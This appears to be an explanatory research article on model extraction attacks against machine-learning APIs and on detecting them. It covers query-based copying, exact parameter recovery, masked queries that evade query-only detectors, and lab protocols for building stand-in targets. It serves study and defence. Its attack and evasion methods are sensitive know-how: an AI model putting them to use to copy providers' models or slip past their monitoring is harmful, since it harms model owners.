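# Studying Model Extraction and Its Detection with Locally Built Target Models

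## What model extraction is and why researchers build their own targets

Model extraction, also called model stealing, means copying a machine-learning model by using its outputs. Someone without access to the model's internals sends it inputs, records the outputs and trains a second model on those input-output pairs. The original is the *target model*, also called the victim, teacher or oracle. The copy is the *substitute model*, also called the surrogate, student or clone. Each input sent to the target is a *query*.

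Model extraction follows from the way companies sell models. A model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure sets from example data. The owner usually keeps the parameters and data private and offers access only through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program submit an input and receive a prediction. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) described an early form of this trade. Customers of Amazon, Google, Microsoft or BigML uploaded data, had the service train a model and then paid or charged others for its predictions. At Google, predictions cost at least 50 cents per 1,000 queries. The owner wants to keep the model secret and the API open, but every prediction reveals some information about the model. Hosted language models have the same problem, with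 text as both input and output.

Some people extract a model to stop paying for access to it, while others want a copy on which to practise attacks. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes extraction as often a step toward other attacks, because whoever holds a copy can search it freely for weaknesses, such as slightly altered inputs that it misclassifies, and then try them on the original.

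### How extraction proceeds

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes a general procedure for extracting neural networks. The extractor gathers a batch of seed inputs, sends them to the target and stores each one with its answer. The extractor then picks an architecture (the arrangement of layers) for the substitute model and training settings such as the learning rate, and trains the substitute on the stored pairs. In each later round, the extractor uses the current substitute to make new artificial inputs, for example inputs close to the boundary where the substitute's answer changes from one class to another. The extractor queries the target with these inputs, adds the new pairs to the store and trains the substitute again. The process stops when the query budget runs out.

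Some attacks don't need the loop. The simplest attack in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) is a single pass over a pool of images followed by ordinary training.

An attack's query budget is also different from the number of queries it needs, and papers often confuse the two. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) treats the budget as an outside limit, which may come from the extractor's money, the service's caps or a detector that cuts the account off. The number needed is a property of the attack itself, and is reached when the substitute model stops improving. An experiment with a budget of 50,000 queries therefore doesn't show that extraction needs that many.

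### What the extractor can aim for

Jagielski and colleagues rank the possible goals of extraction by strictness. The strictest is exact extraction, in which the copy has the same architecture as the target and the same value for every parameter. An attacker cannot achieve this from answers alone if the target is built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), as many networks are. A ReLU outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, so doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged for every input. Reordering the units in a layer, along with their weights, also leaves the output unchanged. Many different sets of parameters therefore give identical answers to every query.

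The strongest result an extractor can get from a target's answers is *functional equivalence*, where the substitute gives the same answer as the target on every possible input. In *fidelity extraction*, the substitute has to match the target's answers, including its mistakes, only on a specified kind of input, usually the kind the target was built for. In *task accuracy extraction*, the substitute only has to do the task well and doesn't need to reproduce the target's mistakes.

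A thief who wants a free product needs an accurate copy and doesn't mind if it corrects some of the target's errors. Someone rehearsing an attack needs a faithful copy, errors included, because the attack has to work on the target. The two goals conflict wherever the target is wrong, since repeating the error makes the copy more faithful but less accurate.

NIST defines extraction strictly, as gaining information about a model's architecture and parameters. Much of the experimental work has a looser goal, which is to copy the model's behaviour. Oliynyk and colleagues found 97 papers with methods for copying behaviour, 47 of them on image classifiers.

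### What the target gives back

A classifier's answer can hold more or less information. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish five levels:

- the label of the likeliest class and nothing else (label-only output)
- that label with its confidence score
- the labels and scores of the few likeliest classes
- confidence scores for every class
- the logits, which are the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities.

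Some services add an explanation, such as a map of the image regions that weighed most in the decision.

Tramèr and colleagues could still extract models without confidence scores, but for some model types they needed up to 100 times as many queries. For language models, the closest thing to a confidence score is the log probability of each candidate token (a word or piece of a word). In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues requested log probabilities from every endpoint they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. Of 710 endpoints, 164 (23%) returned them, with between 5 and 20 values per token. An experiment that provides the extractor with token probabilities therefore represents a minority of the language-model endpoints on that gateway.

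### Neighbouring practices

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, and it becomes extraction when the other model's owner has not agreed to it. Training-data recovery attacks try to recover the examples a model was trained on. In *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, Wang and Luan (2026) classify these as model-to-data attacks and extraction as a model-to-model attack. Side-channel attacks use physical or software traces of the computation, such as power use, electromagnetic emissions or timing.

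The term "model extraction" is used loosely. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) includes the recovery of training data and the theft of prompts, and *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) includes side-channel attacks. The narrow sense, copying a model's behaviour through ordinary queries, is more useful for work on detection, because a side-channel attack that measures power use leaves no trace in a query log.

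### Accuracy and fidelity

Write f for the target and f̂ for the substitute, and take N test inputs x₁ to x_N with correct answers y₁ to y_N. Then:

Accuracy of the substitute = (number of inputs with f̂(xᵢ) = yᵢ) / N

Fidelity = (number of inputs with f̂(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)) / N

Suppose N is 100 and the target is right on 90 inputs. The substitute agrees with the target on 85 of those 90 and on 3 of the 10 inputs the target gets wrong. The substitute is right on 4 of the other 7 of those 10.

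| Target | Substitute | Inputs | Adds to fidelity | Adds to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | same answer | 85 | yes | yes |
| right | different answer, so wrong | 5 | no | no |
| wrong | same wrong answer | 3 | yes | no |
| wrong | right | 4 | no | yes |
| wrong | a different wrong answer | 3 | no | no |

Fidelity is 85 + 3 = 88%, and accuracy is 85 + 4 = 89%.

The substitute is almost as accurate as the target, 89% against 90%, yet the two disagree on 12 inputs. Where the models agree, both are right or both are wrong, so their accuracies cannot differ by more than the share of inputs on which they disagree. High fidelity therefore guarantees similar accuracy. The converse does not hold, because two models that are each 90% accurate can disagree on a fifth of all inputs if they make their errors on different inputs.

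Oliynyk and colleagues add that a substitute's accuracy means little unless the paper also gives the target's accuracy. They recommend reporting accuracy and fidelity together, and found no measure that all 47 image-classifier papers had reported. The terms can also mislead, because Tramèr and colleagues call fidelity "extraction accuracy" and Juuti and colleagues call it "agreement."

### True and false positive rates

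A model's owner can try to detect extraction while it is happening. The detectors described here use only the queries to determine whether to raise an alarm. PRADA, by Juuti and colleagues, analyzes successive queries from one client. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) presents a detector that analyzes a *traffic window*, a group of queries that may come from one account or many.

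Their formal statement carries over to most designs. Ordinary queries come from a distribution P_b and extraction queries from another, P_a. A window in which a fraction ρ of the traffic is extraction comes from the mixture (1 − ρ)P_b + ρP_a, and a benign window comes from P_b alone. Two rates then describe the detector:

True positive rate = flagged windows that contain extraction / all windows that contain extraction

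False positive rate = flagged benign windows / all benign windows

The designer sets a maximum false positive rate and looks for the highest true positive rate achievable within that limit. A true positive rate is hard to interpret without ρ, because a window made up entirely of extraction queries is normally much easier to catch than one where they make up 5% of the traffic.

The share of alarms that are real depends on how common extraction is, as well as on the detector's true and false positive rates. If an operator checks 10,000 windows a day and 10 contain extraction, a detector with a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 1% raises 10 real alarms and about 100 false ones. If 1,000 of the windows contained extraction, the same detector would raise 1,000 real alarms and about 90 false ones. Researchers who compose the traffic for their own experiment cannot learn from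 it how common extraction is in live traffic.

### Why the target is usually home-made

A *stand-in target* is a model that researchers train or host themselves in place of a commercial service. Researchers have used such targets since the start of the modern literature on model extraction. Tramèr and colleagues trained models on public datasets that they considered suitable stand-ins for proprietary ones, and even on Amazon's and BigML's live services they attacked only models in their own accounts. Researchers work this way partly for legal and ethical reasons, but also for scientific reasons that would hold even if every provider gave permission.

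Researchers build their own targets mainly so that they know the target's details. Jagielski and colleagues trained a classifier on a public collection of small photographs and measured its accuracy at 95.75%. Their best substitute reached 93.29% after 4,000 queries, about two and a half points lower. If the target had been a closed service, they would have had no target accuracy to compare with the 93.29%. Knowing the training data also lets researchers check whether it overlaps with the extractor's inputs, since overlap could make an attack look better than it is.

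Researchers who own the target can also run experiments that no outsider could. Jagielski and colleagues wanted to know how closely a trained substitute can match its target, so they gave some substitutes the target's own random seeds, which fix the starting parameters and the order of the training data. On test images of clothing, fidelity was 93.7% with the same seeds and 93.4% with different ones, so the remaining gap was not due to the seeds.

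A stand-in also stays the same until someone changes it, while a commercial endpoint may not. According to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), providers alter models for safety, to save money or in the course of infrastructure work, often without notice. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's responses for weeks before anyone detected them, and at the peak they affected 16% of requests to one model. The best data on how often such changes happen come from *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, in which Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 language-model endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, on 29 of them. The changes are unconfirmed because the two providers that replied to enquiries would not give details. The detection threshold was strict, so small changes probably went undetected.

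That works out to about one change per endpoint every fourteen months, though providers differed widely (none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, nine at Fireworks' 14). A week-long extraction run would usually finish without a change to its endpoint, but a replication a year later would often query an endpoint that had changed. In another field, *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) ran the same prediction task on GPT models for 18 months and found that the size of the error shifted sharply within a day after an endpoint update in November 2024.

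Query fees for a single extraction run are often low, so they are a weak reason on their own to build a local target. According to Oliynyk and colleagues, most image-classifier experiments used fewer than 50,000 queries, and 50,000 would have cost 25 dollars at Google's old minimum price. But data-free extraction, in which the substitute trains only on artificial inputs, usually takes millions of queries, and a careful study repeats each attack over several targets, settings and random seeds. Many services also cap the number of queries, while computing time is the only limit on a local machine.

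The last reason is that other people can repeat the work if the authors publish the model, the data and the code. But six of the 47 papers that Oliynyk and colleagues examined lacked at least some information about the target model.

### What the laboratory leaves out

A laboratory target has no customers, so its benign traffic is a dataset that someone chose, and it does not drift as real use does. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own tests, which ran offline on query text alone, without the timestamps and account records that a provider could also use. The tests also included only a few attempts at evasion by an extractor who knows about the detector. Oliynyk and colleagues present the case against using live APIs as a test bed, but still recommend trying new attacks on them, because a real extractor faces hidden models and query caps.

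No single study design covers all of this, and the evidence on extraction comes in five kinds. Mathematical proofs hold for every model that meets their assumptions. Controlled extraction experiments measure how good a copy an attacker can make with a given budget. Controlled detection experiments measure how well a detector separates extraction from ordinary use in traffic that the researchers composed. Tests on commercial services show whether an attack works on a system the researchers did not design, and reports from operators are the only source on what extractors do in practice.

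## What can be proved about extraction and its detection

The simplest proof concerns logistic regression, a model that sorts inputs into two classes. The model multiplies each of an input's d features by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and converts the total z into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Anyone can undo the last step, since z = ln(p/(1 − p)). Each answer therefore gives the extractor one linear equation:

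w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b = ln(p/(1 − p))

There are d + 1 unknowns, so Tramèr and colleagues need only d + 1 answers, as long as no equation follows from the others. This number does not depend on the size of the training set.

With two features, three queries are enough. The last two columns repeat the calculation with answers rounded to two decimals.

| Query | Answer p | ln(p/(1 − p)) | Equation | Rounded p | ln(p/(1 − p)) |
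|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.2689 | −1.000 | b = −1 | 0.27 | −0.995 |
| (1, 0) | 0.7311 | 1.000 | w₁ + b = 1 | 0.73 | 0.995 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.500 | w₂ + b = −0.5 | 0.38 | −0.490 |

The full answers give b = −1, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0.5, which are all of the model's parameters. The rounded answers give a copy with b = −0.995, w₁ = 1.989 and w₂ = 0.505. The true boundary between the classes crosses the axes at x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 2, and the copy's boundary crosses them at 0.5 and 1.97. The two models disagree only on inputs in the thin wedge between those lines.

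Rounding causes larger errors in z when the model is confident. Near p = 0.5 it shifts z by at most 0.02, but when the answer is 0.99 it can shift z by 0.7, and an answer of 1.00 gives no finite z. An extractor can avoid such inputs, or send extra queries and fit the equations approximately. When Tramèr and colleagues rounded the answers of models with several classes, rounding to four or five decimals made no difference to the attack. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened it, but it still did far better than an attack using labels alone.

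The guarantee gets weaker as models get more complicated. With several classes, the equations are no longer linear, but the fitting problem still has a single best solution, which a standard solver will find. A hidden layer removes that guarantee, because the solver can stop at a solution that is only locally best. Tramèr and colleagues copied a small network with 2,225 parameters at 98.7% fidelity with 2,225 queries and 99.96% with 11,125, but this is experimental evidence rather than a proof.

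### What labels alone reveal

If the service returns only labels, the three queries above yield three inequalities: b is negative, w₁ + b is positive and w₂ + b is negative. Infinitely many models satisfy them. The extractor has to find points where the label changes, because z = 0 only at those points.

The label changes somewhere between (0, 0) and (1, 0), so the extractor queries the midpoint, keeps the half in which the change occurs and repeats. Ten queries locate the crossing at x₁ = 0.5 to within a thousandth. A similar search between (0, 0) and (0, 4) takes twelve queries and finds the crossing at x₂ = 2, and the two points determine the boundary.

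Even a perfect search can't recover the scale of the parameters. A model with b = −10, w₁ = 20 and w₂ = 5 gives the same label as the original on every input, but its probabilities are much more extreme, so it could be useless to someone who wanted the probabilities.

For the two-class models that Tramèr and colleagues trained, a boundary search took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as equation solving. A substitute retrained on points near its own boundary needed 827 queries to agree with the target on more than 99% of inputs.

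### Counting the queries

Learning theorists had studied this kind of search for decades, as the problem of learning a function from the labels of inputs the learner chooses. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018) formalized the link to extraction in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*. For a given class of models and measure of error, an attack extracts the class to within ε, with q queries and confidence γ, if for *every* model in the class it makes at most q queries and, with probability at least γ, produces a copy with error at most ε. Any algorithm that learns the class from inputs it generates itself is therefore an extraction attack with the same query count, since the attacker can just run the algorithm.

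Decades of results on learning therefore apply to extraction. For a model with one feature and a threshold, placing the threshold to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε random examples, but only about log₂(1/ε) chosen ones. When ε is a thousandth, that is roughly 1,000 examples against 10. For linear classifiers with d features, these numbers grow as d/ε and d log(1/ε), ignoring smaller factors. Chandrasekaran and colleagues extracted a linear classifier with 64 features from labels alone in 900 queries, which cost nine cents at Amazon's price at the time. The true and copied weight vectors were at most 0.0001 apart.

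They also proved that a popular idea for a defence fails. Suppose the server gives a wrong label with probability at most ρ, where ρ is below one half. The extractor can repeat each query and take the majority answer. If the original attack needed q queries and failed with probability δ, the new one fails with probability at most 2δ and needs

8/(1 − 2ρ)² × q × ln(q/δ)

queries. With ρ = 0.4, q = 900 and δ = 0.05, that comes to about 1.8 million. This is only an upper bound, and a purpose-built algorithm did the job in 36,546 queries, for $3.65. A server that flips 40% of its labels is also close to worthless to its paying customers.

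The majority vote works only if the server draws fresh noise each time a query is repeated and its error rate stays below one half on every input. If the server stores a wrong answer and returns it again, the extractor gains nothing by repeating the query. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested a defence that violates the error-rate condition by answering each query with a different classifier, drawn at random from a set of accurate ones. The best algorithms for choosing queries failed against this defence, but ordinary training on labelled examples still worked.

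Results of this kind assume that the extractor knows the target's model class. For models built from decision trees, including random forests and gradient boosting, *From Counterfactuals to Trees* gives algorithms that provably reconstruct the target with perfect fidelity, and it bounds the number of queries they need. No comparable theorem covers the usual way of copying a large neural network, which is to train another network on its outputs.

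### Recovering a neural network exactly

An extractor can also copy some neural networks by calculating their parameters. This works on ReLU networks because their output is piecewise linear. If the extractor moves an input along a straight line, the output changes at a constant rate until a hidden unit switches on or off, at which point the slope jumps.

Suppose a first-layer unit computes max(0, 2x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 1) and the output multiplies it by 3. The unit adds (6, 1.5) to the output's slope where it is on and nothing where it is off. The other units contribute equally on both sides of the switch, so they cancel when the extractor subtracts one slope from the other. The difference, (6, 1.5), is proportional to the unit's weights, (2, 0.5). The unknown factor of 3 doesn't matter, because a ReLU's weights can be rescaled without changing the network's output.

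The sign does matter, because a unit that computes max(0, 1 − 2x₁ − 0.5x₂) switches at the same place and produces the same jump as the first unit, but is on where the first is off. The extractor has to settle the sign of every unit in a layer before moving to the next. Trying every combination for a layer of 256 units would take 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

Jagielski and colleagues extracted functionally equivalent copies of two-layer ReLU networks. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov then attacked deeper networks in 2020, using a polynomial number of queries but running time exponential in the number of units. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) reduced the running time to polynomial as well, and demonstrated the method on an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.2 million parameters.

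These attacks relied on precise numerical outputs, which many services don't return. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, extended the polynomial-time claim to attacks that use only the predicted label. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) disputed this in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, finding that the attack's assumptions become less realistic in deeper layers, where meeting them can take exponentially many queries.

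Work in 2026 has removed some of the other obstacles. *Normal Alignment* (2026) reports recovering all the signs exactly from labels in polynomial time. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) makes another slow step, sorting boundary points by the unit that produced them, several orders of magnitude faster. It applies the method to LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) removes the need to know the arrangement of layers in advance.

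Deep layers are still hard to extract in practice. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) gave their attack privileged access to the target's gradients, hidden activations and parameters. In eight runs on their largest synthetic network, the attack still recovered none of the ReLU units in the deepest hidden layer. It recovered 51 to 57 units in that layer when the network used Leaky ReLUs, which let a small signal through when the input is negative.

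The type of unit also matters. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks*, recovered networks whose units have a learned slope for negative inputs. They did this from raw outputs, from all the confidence scores, and from only the top few scores, but left the label-only case open. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) studies a component of many language models, but in isolation, and a customer of a hosted language model can't send inputs directly to one block. None of these results amounts to exact recovery of a commercial language model.

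### Detection from queries alone

Exact recovery of a network probably produces a conspicuous query pattern, because the extractor has to concentrate queries around the points where units switch. Equation solving needn't produce such a pattern, since the d + 1 inputs can be ordinary customer inputs, chosen before any answer arrives and sent in one batch. For a logistic regression that returns precise scores, the extractor's queries may be identical to a customer's, so we can prove without any unproved assumption that no detector can tell the two apart from the queries alone.

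The harder case is a model that an extractor can learn only by choosing unusual inputs. *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) shows that, for some such models, the choice of inputs need not reveal the extractor if a standard conjecture in cryptography is true. *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (Karchmer, 2023) further examines the limits of defences that monitor inputs.

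The conjecture concerns a problem called Learning Parity with Noise (LPN), in which a solver tries to find a secret string of n bits. The solver sees many random n-bit strings, each labeled with a bit that records whether the string and the secret both have a 1 in an odd number of positions. A fraction of these labels are wrong. If they were all correct, Gaussian elimination would recover the secret from about n strings. Nobody knows an efficient method that handles the errors, and the conjecture is that none exists. The result on decision trees needs the stronger conjecture that even subexponential-time algorithms fail.

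Canetti and Karchmer use the puzzle to disguise queries. Suppose the target computes the parity function f(x) = x₁ + x₃, with 1 + 1 = 0, and the extractor wants f(1000). The extractor first queries some random inputs, such as 0110 (answer 1) and 1011 (answer 0), and secretly chooses which of them to combine. Adding these two bit by bit gives the mask 1101. The extractor adds the mask to 1000 and sends the result, 0101, for which the target returns 0. Because f of a sum equals the sum of the f values, the extractor can add the two earlier answers to this one to get f(1000) = 0 + 1 + 0 = 1.

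In the real construction, the mask combines many random inputs, and the extractor flips a few of the mask's bits at random. These flips make some decoded answers wrong, but they turn detecting the masked query into an LPN problem. Decision trees are harder to extract because the extractor can't decode each answer separately. Instead, it pools the answers to find the small groups of input bits whose parity correlates with the model's output, and builds a substitute model from those groups.

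The formal guarantee has two parts. First, the extractor gets a copy whose error is close to that of the best decision tree of polynomial size (one whose size grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of input bits). Second, an efficient program given only random inputs and their answers could produce a fake record of the whole exchange that no other efficient program could tell from the real one.

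This result limits what detectors can do. Suppose ordinary customers send uniformly random inputs, and an efficient detector that judges clients by queries and answers alone wrongly flags 1% of these customers. It must then flag about 1% of covert extractors too, because if it flagged noticeably more, it could be used to tell the real record from the fake one, which would break LPN. Its true positive rate is therefore about the same as its false positive rate. So for decision trees of polynomial size, no such detector can both let these customers through and stop extractors before they get the model, unless the conjecture is false. If random examples were enough to learn the model, the extractor could send those and would need no disguise.

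How much this threatens a detector in practice depends partly on what ordinary traffic looks like. Canetti and Karchmer's decision-tree result assumes that inputs are uniformly random bits, and their masked queries look like random bits too. To an image classifier or a chatbot, such queries would be noise, and a detector could easily flag them. To evade detection there, an extractor would need masked queries that resemble real photographs or real questions, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to make them. The guarantee is also asymptotic. The number of queries grows polynomially, but it could still be far above any service's cap.

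The theorem shows that an undetectable extractor exists, but it doesn't show that the extractors people actually use are undetectable. A detector that catches those is worth having even if a cryptographer could evade it. A detector's perfect score against five known attacks is also no evidence against the theorem, because the theorem concerns a different attack. An operator could reasonably accept both results and not advertise the detector as able to catch every attacker.

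The proof also assumes that the detector sees only queries, an assumption that fits much of the published work. According to *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026), PRADA and two other well-known query detectors see only the submitted queries. A provider can also see information that masking a query doesn't hide, such as who paid, when an account opened and whether forty accounts share one card. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out catching a covert extractor through billing records, but it doesn't guarantee that this will work, since an extractor can disguise its accounts as well as its queries.

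<!-- Note for the editor: the Karchmer (2023) record (S18) is not used. The researcher's note says to drop it if the tool's bar covers the abstract, and that is unresolved. The limit on detectors is derived here from Canetti and Karchmer (2021) instead. If the record is cleared, Karchmer's own definitions of completeness and soundness and the exact theorem should be added. -->

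## How a stand-in target is built

Training a stand-in target is routine, but controlling what the extractor knows about it is harder. A little extra knowledge can raise the scores as much as a better attack would.

Suppose a laboratory wants to find out how well someone could copy a photo classifier that returns only labels. It builds such a classifier, which sorts photographs of birds into ten species. The sizes given for this classifier below are illustrative.

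### Deciding what the extractor knows

The laboratory first writes a threat model, a statement of what the extractor knows, can do and wants. In their survey of 47 papers on image classifiers, Oliynyk and colleagues describe the extractor's knowledge in terms of data, output and architecture. The extractor may have images from the same source as the target's training data (original data), problem-domain data, unrelated images, or no real images. The target may return labels, confidence scores or explanations, and its architecture may or may not match the substitute's. These options give 24 combinations (4 × 3 × 2).

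Few of the surveyed papers stated a threat model, so Oliynyk and colleagues inferred most of them from the experiments. Some papers stated one threat model and tested another. A quarter of the 24 combinations had no papers, and more than half had three or fewer. The most common combination (labels only, unrelated images, different architectures) had at most 11. An extractor who knows more has an easier task, so Oliynyk and colleagues would compare attacks only within a combination, which rules out most comparisons between published results.

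One of the more important gaps is problem-domain data, which has had the least attention of the four kinds even though anyone can collect it, for example by gathering photographs of birds. The count of 24 combinations also leaves out whether each model started from pre-trained weights, because too few papers report this. Including it for both models would raise the count to 96.

The bird laboratory chooses an extractor that has photographs from the target's own collection, sees only the labels the target outputs, does not know the target's architecture and can make up to 10,000 queries.

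### Choosing and dividing the data

Most researchers train the target on a well-known public dataset. CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 very small colour photographs in ten classes such as dogs and ships, appears in 38 of the 47 papers. All but two papers used at least one of CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). Only eight used CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

This habit makes results easier to compare, but the tasks are simple, and an attack that succeeds on them may fail on harder ones. One attack in the survey, which queries the target with noise, copied MNIST classifiers but failed to copy CIFAR-10 classifiers. The bird laboratory should probably also run its attack on a CIFAR-10 target, so that others can compare their results with its own.

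It has 60,000 labelled bird photographs and divides them as follows.

| Part | Photographs | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Target training | 30,000 | training the target |
| Target validation | 3,000 | choosing the target's training settings |
| Extractor's pool | 15,000 | queries for training the substitute |
| Extractor's validation | 2,000 | choosing the substitute's training settings |
| Test set | 10,000 | measuring both models at the end |

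The extractor receives its 17,000 photographs without the species names. Nobody uses the test set to train or tune either model. If a dataset comes with its own test set, Oliynyk and colleagues advise leaving it whole, because results on a reduced test set are hard to compare with earlier results.

The extractor's validation set can't replace the test set, even though a real extractor might have nothing else to measure with. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) trained 180 substitutes for each of three CIFAR-10 targets that returned only labels. One substitute, trained on 1,000 artificial images, scored 93% on the extractor's own validation images, which were also artificial, but 66% on real test photographs. Extractors with a harder dataset than CIFAR-10 instead underestimated their success.

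### Training and freezing the target

The laboratory picks ResNet-34, a 34-layer image network and the most common target in the survey, used in 20 papers. It trains the network from random starting parameters until its accuracy levels off, then measures 92% accuracy on the test set. A laboratory that wants to compare its attack with an older one can reuse the older paper's target. If that target isn't available, Oliynyk and colleagues suggest training a new one to about the same accuracy.

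The target's accuracy matters because substitutes copy right answers much more reliably than wrong ones. *Attackers Can Do Better* gives these figures for substitutes with the target's architecture, trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images:

| Target | Target accuracy | Fidelity | Agreement where target is right | Agreement where target is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet, a smaller network | 91.76% | 90.61% | 94.83% | 43.57% |
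| ResNet-34, from scratch | 93.61% | 93.50% | 98.44% | 21.13% |
| ResNet-34, pre-trained | 97.14% | 96.84% | 98.18% | 51.40% |

Suppose the bird substitute agrees with the target on 97% of the 9,200 photographs the target classifies correctly and 30% of the 800 it misclassifies. That is 8,924 + 240 = 9,164 agreements, a fidelity of 91.6%. If the target were 97% accurate and the two agreement rates stayed the same, fidelity would be 95.0%, more than three points higher, even though the attack had not improved.

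Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber call the target's accuracy a limiting factor on fidelity. Fidelity tends to be lower when the target is less accurate, but it can exceed the target's accuracy, since a substitute that also copied every mistake would reach 100%. In their results, a ResNet-34 substitute agreed with the SimpleNet target on 91.95% of test images, slightly above that target's accuracy.

The laboratory then freezes the target. It saves the parameters to a file, records a checksum and the software versions, and switches off any random component, such as dropout, which disables some units during training. It also fixes how the program resizes and crops photographs. Nobody retrains the target after that, however the attack turns out, because a mix of answers from two versions wouldn't accurately describe either one.

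### The interface and the query count

A small program runs the frozen target, accepting a photograph and returning a species name. The attack code should run separately and have access to the target only through this program. If both models run in the same program, a researcher can easily give the substitute a confidence score or a true label by mistake, and the experiment then tests a different threat model from the one in the paper.

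The interface also logs every query. The bird extractor uses 2,000 of its 10,000 queries on validation photographs, because the target's answers show which training settings copy it best. That leaves 8,000 for training. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend including validation queries in the total, but the budgets in *Attackers Can Do Better*, from 1,000 to 45,000, count only training images. The paper also reports fidelity on 5,000 validation images, which takes 5,000 more answers from the target, so its smallest attack used 6,000 queries when validation is included.

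After the attack, the researchers send the target the 10,000 test photographs to measure fidelity. These queries belong in a separate log, since the extractor learns nothing from them.

A raw query count is hard to interpret without the size of the task, so Oliynyk and colleagues divide it by the number of images in the target's training set. For the bird attack, this gives 10,000 / 30,000, or about 0.33 queries per training image. Most attacks in the survey used between 0.01 and 1 query per training image, while data-free attacks with millions of queries used at least 100.

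### Overlap with the target's training data

The bird extractor's photographs come from the same collection as the target's but do not overlap with them. Oliynyk and colleagues count this as original data but acknowledge that others would call it problem-domain data. In the literature, "original data" can therefore mean new images from the same source or the target's own training images. *ML-Doctor* (2021) tested the two cases separately, running its extraction attack once with part of the target's training data and once with a separate set.

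The distinction matters because a network usually classifies nearly all of its training images correctly, so an extractor who sends those images gets back something close to the true labels. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, the extractor's CIFAR-10 images came from the same training set as the target's, and one substitute reached 96.67% accuracy, compared with 93.61% for its target. This substitute, which also started from pre-trained weights, most likely did better because it had in effect learned from the true labels. This result is weak evidence about what an extractor could do without the owner's training images, which few extractors have.

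Overlap can also arise by accident. CINIC-10, which Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber used as problem-domain data, is a public dataset that combines CIFAR-10's images with shrunken photographs from ImageNet, a much larger collection. Anyone who uses it against a CIFAR-10 target has to remove the CIFAR-10 images first. Supposedly unrelated images may also share classes with the target's data. Karmakar and Basu (2023), in *Marich*, queried a CIFAR-10 classifier with ImageNet photographs on the grounds that the two datasets have different classes, but ImageNet includes many breeds of dog, and "dog" is one of CIFAR-10's ten classes.

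The bird laboratory has a similar problem, because photographers shoot in bursts and nearly identical pictures of one bird can end up in both sets. It finds 400 exact or near copies in the extractor's pool and removes them, which leaves more than enough images for 8,000 training queries. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend this kind of check, and note that some researchers remove the shared images while others keep them and report their number.

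Even "data-free" extraction can depend indirectly on real photographs if the image generator was trained on them. *Attackers Can Do Better* used artificial images from Stable Diffusion, which was trained on an enormous number of real pictures. These images were still a poor replacement for real ones. In one set of runs, they gave a fidelity of 77%, compared with 90% for CINIC-10 and 93% for CIFAR-10.

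### Shared pre-trained weights

A pre-trained network is first trained on a large general dataset, usually ImageNet, and then on its specific task. Only 7 of the 47 papers report whether the target was pre-trained, and 18 report whether the substitute was.

Failing to report how a target was initialized can hide a large effect. Two of the three targets in *Attackers Can Do Better* are ResNet-34 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one from scratch and one starting from ImageNet weights. A SimpleNet substitute, trained from scratch on 45,000 artificial images, agreed with the from-scratch target on 68% of test photographs but with the pretrained target on only 51%. A reader who didn't know how the targets were initialized could easily attribute the 17-point difference to the attack.

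Pre-trained substitutes with real CIFAR-10 images showed the opposite pattern. A pre-trained ResNet-34 reached a fidelity of 93.50% on the from-scratch target and 96.84% on the pre-trained one. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber conclude that extraction works best when the substitute is trained in the same way as the target.

This also weakens their case that accurate targets are easier to copy. The most accurate of the three targets was the only pre-trained one, so shared ImageNet weights may explain part of the high fidelity. SimpleNet substitutes trained from scratch on real CIFAR-10 images copied the less accurate ResNet-34 slightly better, at 91.41% against 90.33%. Separating the two effects would require comparing targets that differ in accuracy but started from the same weights.

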